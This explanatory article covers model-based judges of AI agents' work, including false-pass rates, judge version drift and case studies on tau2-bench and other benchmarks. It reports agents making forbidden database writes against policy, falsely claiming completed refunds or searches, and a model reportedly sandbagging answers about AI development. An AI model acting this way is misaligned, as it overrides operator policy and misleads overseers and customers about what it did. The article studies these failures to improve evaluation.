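# Model-based judges of AI agents' work: how reliable they are and how they can be manipulated

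## What is a model-based judge, and when does an agent's work need one?

A model-based judge is a language model that evaluates another system's work, usually by giving a pass/fail verdict or a score. Engineers also call it an autograder or an LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). Increasingly, the work comes from an agent, a language model that uses tools to do things such as edit files, change database records or issue payments. Agents produce more work than people have time to read, and much of it (a diagnosis, a plan, a written report) has no single correct form that ordinary code could check for. Human grading is slow and expensive, which is the reason *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives for the move to automated grading. But judges make mistakes, such as approving work that is wrong, and the agent's text can influence the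 verdict of the judge that reads it.

### History

Automatic grading of text long relied on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which were built for translation and summaries. They count overlaps between a text and a reference, so they work poorly when many different answers would be acceptable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using a strong language model as the grader instead. The model's verdicts agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes early judges that picked the better of two answers or graded a single answer on a scale, and systems such as G-Eval and Prometheus that added explicit scoring guides. Developers then used the verdicts in training, as rewards and to filter synthetic data. By 2024 Jiayi Pan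 and colleagues were applying model-based evaluation to agents. The 80% figure does not carry over to that use, because it measures agreement with people's preferences among chat answers rather than the ability to tell whether an agent completed a task, such as issuing a refund.

### A double charge

Suppose an online shop discovers that it charged some customers twice in March. It gives an agent access to the code, the server logs and the payment system, and assigns it a ticket to find the fault, repair it, refund the affected customers and write an incident report. The agent searches the logs, edits one file, runs the tests, issues 212 refunds and writes a two-page report. According to the report, the payment service timed out, the shop's software sent each charge again, and nothing flagged the second charge as a duplicate.

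An agent's trajectory is the record of its messages, stated reasoning, tool calls and tool results during a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world outside the conversation when the run ends. For example, an agent's message that it has booked a flight is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

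Code can settle part of the shop's problem. It can check whether the test suite passes, whether the payment database holds a refund record for a given order, and whether the refund equals the duplicate charge. These are deterministic checks, rules applied by ordinary code that always give the same verdict on the same input. Anthropic advises developers to use such checks where possible and to use judges where necessary or for extra flexibility. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside people, doesn't use judges for anything that code can compute from the recorded state of the system. *OpenComputer* (2026) provides evidence for this preference. Its hard-coded checks matched human graders on 113 of 120 desktop tasks, while a judge matched them on 95.

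Code can answer other questions only after somebody supplies the right answer. To check whether an agent refunded every customer the shop had charged twice, and nobody else, code needs a correct list to compare against. An engineer has to draw up that list, and it does not exist at the start of an incident. A check can also be too rigid. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk with a rule checker and later tried an extra rule that required the agent's steps in one exact order. The extra rule caught all 50 planted faults of the kind it targeted, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had cleared. In 25 of those 27, the agent had escalated the case more than once. Anthropic reports a similar problem with the benchmark CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, in part because the grading code expected 96.124991… and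 rejected 96.12. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and made the agent's software less restrictive.

A person or a model has to judge whether the agent's report states the right cause and describes the work fairly. A correct diagnosis can be worded in many ways, and code cannot search for fairness. For example, the agent's first edit might have broken the invoice page for ten minutes, and the report might describe this only as "brief follow-up work". If an engineer builds a test that forces a timeout and checks for a second charge, code can check much of the diagnosis. But building that test requires much of the understanding that the report was meant to supply.

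Real tasks mix criteria that can be checked by exact matching with criteria that need a judge. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) writes each task as a list of criteria and assigns each one to exact matching or to a judge. Across its 75 tasks, 54 criteria went to exact matching and 132 to judges. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that run agents commercially and found that 74% relied on human checking, 52% on judges and 42% on rule-based checks, with many teams combining methods.

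### One judging call, step by step

To get a verdict on the incident report, the shop's software assembles a prompt, sends it to the judge and reads the reply. UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the manual for the grading functions in the institute's test software Inspect, describes a typical prompt as containing the question (here, the ticket), the submission (the incident report), a criterion and grading instructions.

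The scoring guide consists of the criterion and the instructions. A usable guide might tell the judge to pass a report only if the cause it names accounts for the log entries and it mentions every effect that customers noticed. A guide that only asked "Is this a good report?" would leave the judge to invent a standard. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each dimension of quality and giving the judge an explicit option, such as "Unknown", for when it lacks the information to decide. Mohammadi's prompts contain an eight-point procedure for handling refunds, a list of six failure types, and a request for a confidence figure between 0.5 (a coin flip) and 1.0 (certain).

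Then somebody has to choose what the judge gets to read. You and colleagues write the standard arrangement as

ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the work under judgement, C is the context that the user supplies with it, and ŷ is the verdict. Apart from what the model learned in training, nothing outside x and C can affect ŷ. Inspect by default supplies only the original task and the final answer, and a developer has to switch on the rest of the conversation. The choice matters a great deal. In Mohammadi's refund desk, an agent that skips the eligibility check and refunds the correct amount sends the customer the same reply as an agent that did everything properly. A judge that reads only the request and the reply receives identical text in both cases, so no amount of ability will help it tell them apart. The shop's incident report, likewise, need not reveal that the agent never opened the logs for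 the worst day in March. The trajectory would.

Even the full trajectory may not show whether the agent succeeded. For example, the payment tool may have returned "refund accepted", but the bank may have reversed the payment that night. Some newer judges query the database or rerun the code before giving a verdict, but an ordinary judge has only the text it is given.

The judge now writes its answer. In Mohammadi's format, it writes its reasoning first, so that it works out the argument before choosing a verdict. It then gives the verdict, the failure type and a confidence figure. Judges that see every step must also name the first one that went wrong. Putting the reasoning first does not guarantee that it produced the verdict.

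Finally, ordinary code reads the judge's answer. Inspect prompts the judge to finish with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect, and uses a search pattern to find the last grade in the text. If the shop connects the grade to a gate, a checkpoint that can stop an agent's action or send it back, the grade decides whether the code change goes live.

### What "provider-backed" implies

A provider-backed judge is a model accessed through an AI company's paid interface. The user sends and receives text but doesn't control the model or its updates.

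The model behind a name on such an interface can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company changed the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A judge that the shop had set up under that name would have become a different judge three times in four months without the shop changing its code. OpenAI recommends other models for production use, but the behaviour of a model with a more specific name can also change. On 25 September the company fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two live models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Anthropic, by contrast, states that it does not alter the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, although shorter aliases for its older models can come to refer to a different model. Providers can also vary a model's behaviour by subject.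 Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, at its release, would quietly downgrade its own answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. A lab that used it to judge that kind of work could have had a weaker judge than it thought.

Changing the version of a judge model can seriously distort its measurements. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of openly downloadable models score the same machine-learning research proposals. When they replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2, the new judge gave 93% of the proposals one and the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so a person skimming the output might not have noticed the problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) covers five version updates of hosted models that score essays. Agreement with the reference scores clearly shifted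 in four of them, up in some and down in others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax models as judges and found no reliable improvement from one to the next.

Providers eventually withdraw the models used as judges. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, which judged the main experiments in *HAS-Bench*, on 14 January 2027. After that, other researchers will not be able to reproduce its verdicts through the standard interface.

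Every verdict also costs money, because providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word. If the shop's trajectory runs to 50,000 tokens and the judge writes 1,000, one verdict costs 11 cents from GPT-6 Sol and about half a cent from the smaller GPT-6 Luna at OpenAI's September 2026 prices. According to Microsoft's *Grader* documentation, the number of calls is test cases times runs times judges per case, so five cases with five runs each and one judge take 25 calls. Looram and colleagues found that panels of small models cost about 5% as much as panels of large ones, but agreed with them on only 76% to 90% of criteria.

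Some calls to the judge fail, for example because the provider is overloaded, the judge declines the request, or the answer contains no readable grade. The shop's software then needs a rule for handling the missing verdict, and existing tools use different ones. UK AISI's Inspect leaves an unreadable verdict unscored. Microsoft's grader attempts a call up to three times and records a score of 0 if every attempt fails. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict the effects of actions, sends missing or malformed verdicts to a second judge. Mohammadi's software would have counted an unreadable answer as "no fault found", though the case never arose in 2,000 verdicts. Under that rule, the shop's gate would clear a report that had not been judged.

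### Counting wrong verdicts

To learn how far to trust its judge, the shop needs cases where it knows the truth. It takes 200 old incident reports and has senior engineers decide whether each one named the right cause. Their decisions are the reference labels, the verdicts that count as true when someone tests a judge. (For a question like "did the refund go through?", the label can come from the system's own records.) Suppose the results look like this:

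| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report is wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Report is right | 144 | 16 | 160 |

The 10 wrong reports that the judge passed are false passes, and the 16 right ones that it failed are false fails. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong work that the judge passes, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. Two other figures make the judge look better. False passes make up only 5% of all 200 reports, and the judge agrees with the engineers on 87% of them, though a judge that passed every report would agree on 80%.

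The false-pass rate also differs from the chance that a given pass is wrong, because that chance depends on how much of the agent's work is bad. In the table, 10 of 154 passes are wrong, about 6%. If the agent got worse and half its reports were wrong, about 22% of passes would be wrong, even if the judge's error rates stayed the same.

Some judges return a suspicion score instead of a verdict. For those, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. If two failed reports score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the failed report scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *From Confident Closing to Silent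 Failure* (2026), no judge had an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from true ones on a customer-service benchmark. The AUROC measures only how well a judge ranks cases, so the shop would still have to choose the score at which a report fails, and that choice determines the false-pass rate.

### Work that people cannot fully check

The shop's engineers could check the incident report themselves if they had a free afternoon. Scalable oversight is the harder problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of it. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues stressed the need to make good use of limited human attention, while in 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues stressed that the system may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. *The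 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes the field as research on how less capable systems might oversee more capable ones.

Judges are an obvious tool when people don't have time to check all of an agent's work. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production*, every team that used judges paired them with human review. Some teams had the judge score its confidence in each output, then sent the low-confidence outputs to experts and had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. It is much less clear whether judges help when people lack the skill to evaluate the work, since the judge may lack it too.

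This is why developers add a judge to deterministic checks instead of replacing them. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that when work must pass both the checks and the judge, the false-pass rate cannot exceed that of the checks alone, even if the judge is poor or has been deceived. Any wrong work that gets through must have passed the checks, so it would have got through without the judge too. However, requiring both produces more false fails. If work has to pass only one of the two, the false-pass rate cannot be lower than that of the checks alone, because the judge can pass wrong work that the checks reject.

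Weighted scores can also let an agent pass with part of the task undone, and the flaw is harder to see. Looram and colleagues compute a task's score as S = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and vᵢ is 1 if the criterion passes and 0 otherwise. The task passes when S reaches a threshold. In the shop example, the tests might have a weight of 40, the refunds 30, the stated cause 20 and the fairness of the report 10, with a threshold of 70. An agent that repaired the code but refunded nobody would still pass if the judge accepted both the stated cause and the report's fairness.

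The guarantee covers only what the deterministic checks can confirm, which is the shop's tests and its refund records. No judge can weaken that guarantee. But the checks can't determine whether the report names the true cause, so a wrong diagnosis gets through whenever the judge accepts it.

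## How often does a judge's verdict match what the agent did?

Researchers who compared judges' verdicts with known outcomes have found false-pass rates from about 1% to more than 90%. One of the more detailed comparisons, Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), falls near the high end of that range. Im ran customer-service agents through 2,160 episodes, each a single conversation in which an agent handles a customer's request from start to finish, and scored each episode in four ways.

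### Four evaluators, 2,160 episodes

The episodes come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change records under a written company policy. Im ran 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks 24 times each. The agents were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and Im switched several safeguards on and off, without a significant effect on how often the agents changed records they should have left alone. The four evaluators were:

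- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key;
- a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which reads the trajectory but sees neither the answer key nor the company policy;
- the same judge with the policy added to its prompt;
- a write check, which compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

The judge ruled on every episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed. The judge's consistency is less impressive given that it passed about 96% of all episodes, since two judges that each passed 96% at random would agree 92% of the time.

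### A forbidden cancellation

In one episode, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow the cancellation, but the agent uses the cancellation tool to cancel it anyway. The conversation ends politely, and the judge passes it. The benchmark's scoring fails the episode because the final database differs from the answer key, but the airline can't tell from a "fail" alone what went wrong.

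The write check does. A write is a change to the database, and the check needs only two yes-or-no facts about each episode:

| | Agent made a write | Agent made no write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task called for a write | Pass | Fail (missed action) |
| Task called for no write | Fail (forbidden write) | Pass (correct refusal) |

Im takes the first fact from the benchmark's answer key, where a task calls for a write if its list of correct actions contains one. The second comes from the tool log, where a write counts if the tool returned no error. The cancellation belongs in the bottom-left cell. The check is deterministic and makes no model call, so it costs almost nothing to run.

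A company has no answer key for live requests, but it could specify for each type of request whether the agent should write any data. At the online shop, a ticket that asks only for a diagnosis should leave the payment records unchanged. This check can't judge the content of a write, so an agent that refunds the wrong customers would still pass if the ticket called for refunds.

With all safeguards off, agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 episodes (11%). Of those 60 episodes, 58 were in the airline tasks, where the policy contains many more conditions that require the agent to refuse.

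### What people said about the same episodes

The benchmark's scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. For each episode, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to make or withhold a write. They met to settle their disagreements. Im picked the 120 to cover different patterns of disagreement between the evaluators, then weighted the results to estimate figures for all 2,160 episodes.

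By that estimate, the agents handled the request correctly in 56.8% of episodes. The benchmark's scoring matched the human labels on this question 81.8% of the time, the write check 76.6%, the judge with the policy 62.2% and the judge without it 58.4%. A rule that passed every episode would have matched 56.8% of the time, so the judge without the policy was only 1.6 percentage points better. On whether the agent followed the policy, all four evaluators did slightly worse than a rule that always answered "yes".

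The annotators' labels also make the 929 disputed passes slightly weaker evidence against the judge. Im's error figures imply that the annotators considered about a quarter of the episodes that the benchmark failed to be successful. The lenient judge was right to pass those episodes, which the benchmark failed because its answer key was too rigid.

The labelled sample contained 11 forbidden writes, and the judge passed all 11, with or without the policy in its prompt. The write check was bound to catch all 11, because it looks for writes that the task did not call for, and Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if it contained such a write and the annotators rejected the agent's decision. A fairer test is the full set of 53 episodes in which the annotators thought the decision to write or not to write was wrong. The benchmark's scoring caught 40 of these, the write check caught 24,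 and the small judge caught between 6 and 9 across four set-ups. In most of the cases that the write check missed, the task did call for a write, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

The judge passed nearly all the forbidden writes even when it saw the full text. In the first run, Im's software had cut long tool results to 600 characters and removed the middle of long trajectories, which affected at least 57 of the 120 labelled episodes. Im ran the judge again without these cuts, and it passed 10 of the 11 forbidden writes without the policy and all 11 with it.

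### Stronger judges

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, and Im repeated the test on the 120 labelled episodes with two stronger ones from the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem at length before it answers. All the judges in this table read the full text:

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
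| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-4.1 was hardly better than the smaller version. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, was clearly better than either, but it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. Adding the policy made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. It passed none of the forbidden writes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had found correct on all three questions. An airline that required its approval would have blocked most of its agents' good work.

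No judge matched the human labels significantly more often than the write check did. GPT-5.6 Sol and the write check could still differ in accuracy, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them on the task question runs from 14 points in the write check's favour to 8 points in Sol's.

Microsoft researchers found a similar trade-off in judges of web-browsing agents. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replaced the models in two existing judges with the stronger GPT-5.2. On 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, the false-pass rate of the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark fell from 45% to 10%, but its false-fail rate (the share of correct work that it failed) rose from 24% to 44%. For the other judge, WebJudge, the false-pass rate fell from 22% to 7% and the false-fail rate rose from 33% to 57%. The trade-off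 was milder on a second set of 106 runs, where the new model cut the WebVoyager judge's false-pass rate from 60% to 28% and raised its false-fail rate only from 12% to 18%.

### What a pass is worth

A user who sees a "pass" wants to know how likely it is that the work is right. Im's figures allow a calculation, but they need converting first. Im reports 39.9% false passes and 1.8% false fails for the small judge. These are shares of all episodes, which is why they add up to 100% with the 58.4% agreement (apart from rounding). The false-pass rate is a share of the wrong episodes only, and 43.2% of episodes were wrong:

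- chance of a pass when the work is wrong: 39.9 / 43.2 = 92%
- chance of a pass when the work is right: (56.8 − 1.8) / 56.8 = 97%

The judge passed nearly everything, and it passed wrong work nearly as often as right work. Bayes' rule turns these two rates into the value of a pass. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite:

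odds that the work is right, given a pass = odds before the verdict × (chance of a pass if right / chance of a pass if wrong)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much a pass should change anyone's mind, and a ratio of 1 means not at all. For the small judge:

- odds before the verdict: 56.8 / 43.2 = 1.31
- likelihood ratio: 96.8 / 92.4 = 1.05
- odds after a pass: 1.31 × 1.05 = 1.38
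- probability after a pass: 1.38 / (1 + 1.38) = 58%

After a pass verdict, the airline could be 58% confident that the agent had handled the request correctly, up from 57% before reading it.

GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy had 13.1% false passes and 13.2% false fails. It passed 43.6 / 56.8 = 77% of right work and 13.1 / 43.2 = 30% of wrong work, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.5. The odds go from 1.31 to about 3.3, and a pass raises the probability from 57% to 77%. The same steps give these values for the other evaluators:

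| Evaluator | Right work passed | Wrong work passed | Chance that a pass is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 97% | 92% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 77% | 30% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 26% | 0% | 100% |
| Write check | 97% | 50% | 72% |
| Benchmark's scoring | 80% | 16% | 87% |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct every time it passed the agent's work in this sample, but the airline would rarely see a pass. Its fails gave almost no information, because about half of the work it failed was correct.

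The likelihood ratio also lets a user apply the result to an agent that fails more or less often, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. If an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, the odds that it got a given task right start at 9 to 1, and a pass from GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy raises the probability to 96%. If the agent gets only 20% right, a pass raises the probability to 39%. The judge's error rates may change, however, because a better agent's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

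Other judges have done much better than Im's. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, the default judge passed 32 of the 44 runs that people passed and only 2 of the 56 that people failed. It was about 20 times as likely to pass a run that people passed as one that people failed, and 32 of its 34 passes were correct.

Rosset and colleagues built their own judge, the Universal Verifier, which writes a scoring guide for the task before it is given the run, picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and checks separately for unrequested side effects. Its false-pass rate was 1% on the 140 in-house runs and 8% on the other 106. Although both rates are low, a pass was much more reliable on the in-house runs. The published accuracy implies that more than half of those runs had succeeded and that about 99% of the judge's passes were correct.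 In the other set, only about one run in six had succeeded, so only 60% to 65% of its passes were correct. The 8% rate is also more trustworthy, because Rosset and colleagues had used the in-house runs to tune the judge.

The tradeoff was a false-fail rate of 31% to 32% on both sets. That may suit a company with enough people to recheck work that was wrongly failed, or a lab that filters training data and can discard some good examples.

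### Judges that fail nearly everything

The small judge in Im's study passed too many runs, but some other judges fail too many. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, had Mistral-Small-24B, a fairly small open model, read 660 airline and retail runs from an earlier version of the same benchmark and score each from 0 to 100 for how likely the agent was to have failed. It gave 640 of the runs (97%) a score of 100 and the other 20 a score of 0. Only 64 runs had succeeded, and the judge gave all of them 100, so the 20 runs it passed had all failed.

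This judge still agreed with the true outcome on 576 of the 660 runs, or 87%. That figure is high because the agent, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, failed 90% of the time, so a rule that always answered "failed" would have scored 90%. Im's judge had a much lower agreement rate, 58%, but neither judge was of much use.

To give the judge a fairer test, Naagarajan and Streif then asked it for a yes-or-no verdict and used the probability it assigned to "failed" as an almost continuous score. That score's AUROC was 0.433, no better than guessing. Counting the agent's steps gave 0.716, because failing runs tended to be longer. They tested only one judge with one prompt, but the result fits with *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies got above 0.65 on tau2-bench.

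*PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents comply with policies, includes another over-strict judge. People found violations in 42 of 207 cases (20%), but the judge reported them in 159 (77%), with 121 false alarms and 4 missed violations. Only 24% of the cases it flagged contained a violation, barely more than the 20% among all cases. Of the 48 cases it cleared, 44 (92%) had no violation, compared with 80% of all cases. A judge that usually gives the same verdict can therefore provide some information when it gives the other one, although the 20 passes in Naagarajan and Streif's study show that the rarer verdict can also be worthless.

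False alarms become a bigger problem as agents improve. Naagarajan and Streif calculate this for their own detector, which compares signals from an agent's run, including the model's internal activity, with those from runs known to be good. At one setting, it catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of good runs. If 5% of runs fail, only a quarter of its alarms are real, and if 1% fail, only 6% are. The detector is not a judge, but a judge with the same error rates would have the same problem, and its users might soon stop reading its alarms.

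### Where judges did well

Several groups that checked the judges in their own benchmarks report high agreement with people. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training and test environment for agents that use computers, three annotators re-scored runs from 16 applications without seeing the judge's score. Of 480 runs that the judge had accepted, the annotators rated 475 as full successes and 5 as partial successes. Of 480 that it had rejected, they rated 25 as full successes. Adjusted for how often the judge accepts runs in practice, its rate of agreement with the annotators was 97%.

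*RideWay* (2026) gave a panel of three judges both the trajectory and the final state of the system. The panel agreed with a human annotator on 68 of 75 runs (90.7%). All 7 disagreements came from the 45 runs by weaker agents, and 5 of them were false fails. Im's small judge had no separate record of the final state, which may explain part of the gap between the two results, but the tasks and models also differed.

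Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by phone-operating agents from six benchmarks, had people label each run as a success or a failure, and tested six judging methods with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, while always answering "success" would have scored 53%. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest with a simple method that showed it the agent's actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. The elaborate methods from earlier benchmarks did not reliably beat this method. Showing the judge up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points.

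Even at that level, the direction of the errors depended on the model. When Wang and colleagues examined the runs that nearly every method got wrong, one model mostly rejected successes and another mostly accepted failures. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents that work with personal data, the errors were almost balanced. The judge disagreed with people on 148 individual criteria. It was too lenient on 79 of them and too strict on 69.

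Finding the mistake in a failed run is a different task from deciding whether the run failed. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a system that Huawei uses on its own platform. Ordinary code first marks steps that look like errors or warnings, removes repetition and shortens the trajectory to at most 50,000 characters. One call to a judge then produces scores, a list of the steps where the run may have gone wrong, and an explanation.

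Phan and colleagues tested LiteTrajEval on 73 failed runs in which people had marked the faulty steps. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it reported at least one faulty step in 43 of 44 runs by a general-purpose agent system and in 26 of 29 retail runs. Without a judge, the marking rules found faults in 25 and 9 of these runs. When LiteTrajEval reported a fault, it usually pointed to the right area. It came within three steps of 64 of the 77 faults that people had marked in the general-purpose runs and 23 of 28 in the retail runs. An older system that makes several model calls per run found 35 of 77 and 16 of 27, and cost six times as much with the same model.

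One of the retail runs resembles Im's cancellation. A customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose, which the policy didn't allow, and the agent cancelled the entire order. LiteTrajEval flagged both the cancellation and the agent's earlier false statement that it could cancel only the hose.

But every run in this test had failed, so Phan and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A judge that reported a faulty step in every run would have had a perfect detection rate, and Naagarajan and Streif's judge, which failed 97% of the runs it judged, would have looked excellent. The figures for finding the right step are more informative, but they need to be compared with those of a simple rule. In Naagarajan and Streif's retail runs, a rule that always named the last step as the faulty one was right 96% of the time, largely because of how they had defined the faulty step when an agent gave up.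 Phan and colleagues don't compare LiteTrajEval with such a rule.

### Judges against fixed checks on the desktop

*OpenComputer* found that hard-coded checks agreed with people on 113 of 120 desktop tasks, while a model judge agreed with them on 95. The gap was smaller on individual criteria, where the checks agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. Each task has about seven criteria on average and succeeds only if all of them are met, so an error on one criterion can change the verdict on the whole task.

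The judge worked from the agent's actions, its stated reasoning and selected screenshots, and could request more screenshots. The mistakes it missed were often tiny on the screen. For example, an agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. The hard-coded checks read the file's contents or the application's settings directly.

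The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. The benchmark's developers left out the 17 generated tasks whose criteria code could not reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes, so the remaining 120 tasks suit fixed checks. Part of the checks' accuracy also came from using a language model. In a separate set of 450 practice tasks, the developers compared the checks with a model's verdicts and found disagreements on 159. The checks were wrong in 76 of these, and an automated procedure repaired 68. Before the repairs, the checks agreed with people on about 85% of the 120 tasks, not far above the judge's 79%.

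### How far the figures carry

Most of these results come from small samples. If a judge passes 6 of 11 forbidden writes, its true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 83%, and a judge that passes none of 11 could still have a true rate as high as 28%. For the judge that passed 2 of 56 failed runs in *MM-ToolSandBox*, the range is from under 1% to about 12%. These ranges assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not, so the real uncertainty is larger. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for tool-using agents because they report a judge's reliability as one overall figure from a small sample, with no breakdown by task difficulty or by whether the judge had the right answer to compare with.

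The most pessimistic AUROC figures and Im's results also come from one family of benchmarks. Im and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* used tau2-bench, Naagarajan and Streif used its predecessor, and the retail runs in Phan and colleagues' test come from the same family. In these benchmarks, success depends on the database, and the right response to a request is often a polite refusal. Judges may do better where success is easier to see, but web tasks aren't reliably easier to judge. According to Rosset and colleagues, AgentRewardBench, an earlier test of judges on 1,302 expert-labelled web runs, found that no judge was right more than 70% of the time when it passed a run.

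Im's study also used older models. Its agents ran on models from April 2025, and its strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is older than the GPT-6 models that OpenAI now sells. All the judges came from one company. Newer agents fail less often, so a pass is more likely to be correct even if the judge's error rates stay the same, and newer judges may have lower error rates.

Finally, the reference labels contain mistakes. After outside annotators had labelled each run, Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on task success, nearly always from success to failure, because the judge had pointed out a problem they had missed. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation. But where the judge was right, the original labels had counted its correct verdict of failure as an error.

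## Why do judges pass failed work when nobody is trying to fool them?

A judge can pass failed work either because the text it reads lacks evidence of the failure or because it doesn't use evidence that is there. Giving the judge more text helps only in the first case, and a better prompt or a more capable model helps only in the second.

A judge lacks evidence of a failure if it would have read the same text had the agent done the task properly. In Mohammadi's refund desk example, an agent can skip the eligibility check and still send the same reply. Any difference in the text would give the judge at least some evidence.

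### A page that the agent never opened

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a clear case of missing evidence. Flynt simulated 60 days of a company's messages, tickets and documents and let an agent search them. One question was whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared in the company's document library on 2 March. The page had appeared, but the agent never opened it. The agent answered that Jamie had created no such page, named a colleague's page instead, and cited a meeting in support.

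Two judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, read only the question and the agent's written answer, which they scored 0.9 and 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with having checked "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the document library), although it had no record of the agent's searches. Flynt's scoring uses ordinary code to compare the search log with a list of the places where the agent should have looked. The code gave the answer 0 and the search 0.273. For questions of this type, the answer counts for 30% and the search for 70%, so the combined score was 0.191.

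This is a single example, and Flynt did not test whether the same judges would have caught the error if they had seen the search log. They couldn't detect the error without that evidence, but its absence doesn't explain why they gave high scores. A judge that cannot see whether an agent searched has good reason to answer "unknown", an option Anthropic advises developers to offer. These two judges instead accepted a well-written account of a search as evidence that the search had happened.

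Some evidence lies outside the agent's run. In an example from You and colleagues, a medical report recommends a dosage. A judge without access to current prescribing information has to rely on what it learned in training, and it may mark down a correct approach that it doesn't know.

### False success

A false success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state shows that it did not. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way, but the database has no record of the refund. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani looked for such cases in two collections of agent runs.

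The larger collection has 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, of which 1,730 failed. Advani labelled the failures with a text search. A failed run counted as a false success if the agent's last message contained a completion phrase, such as "successfully" or "has been", and no failure phrase, such as "I cannot". The search labelled 616 runs as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as unclear. Human labels matched the search's labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

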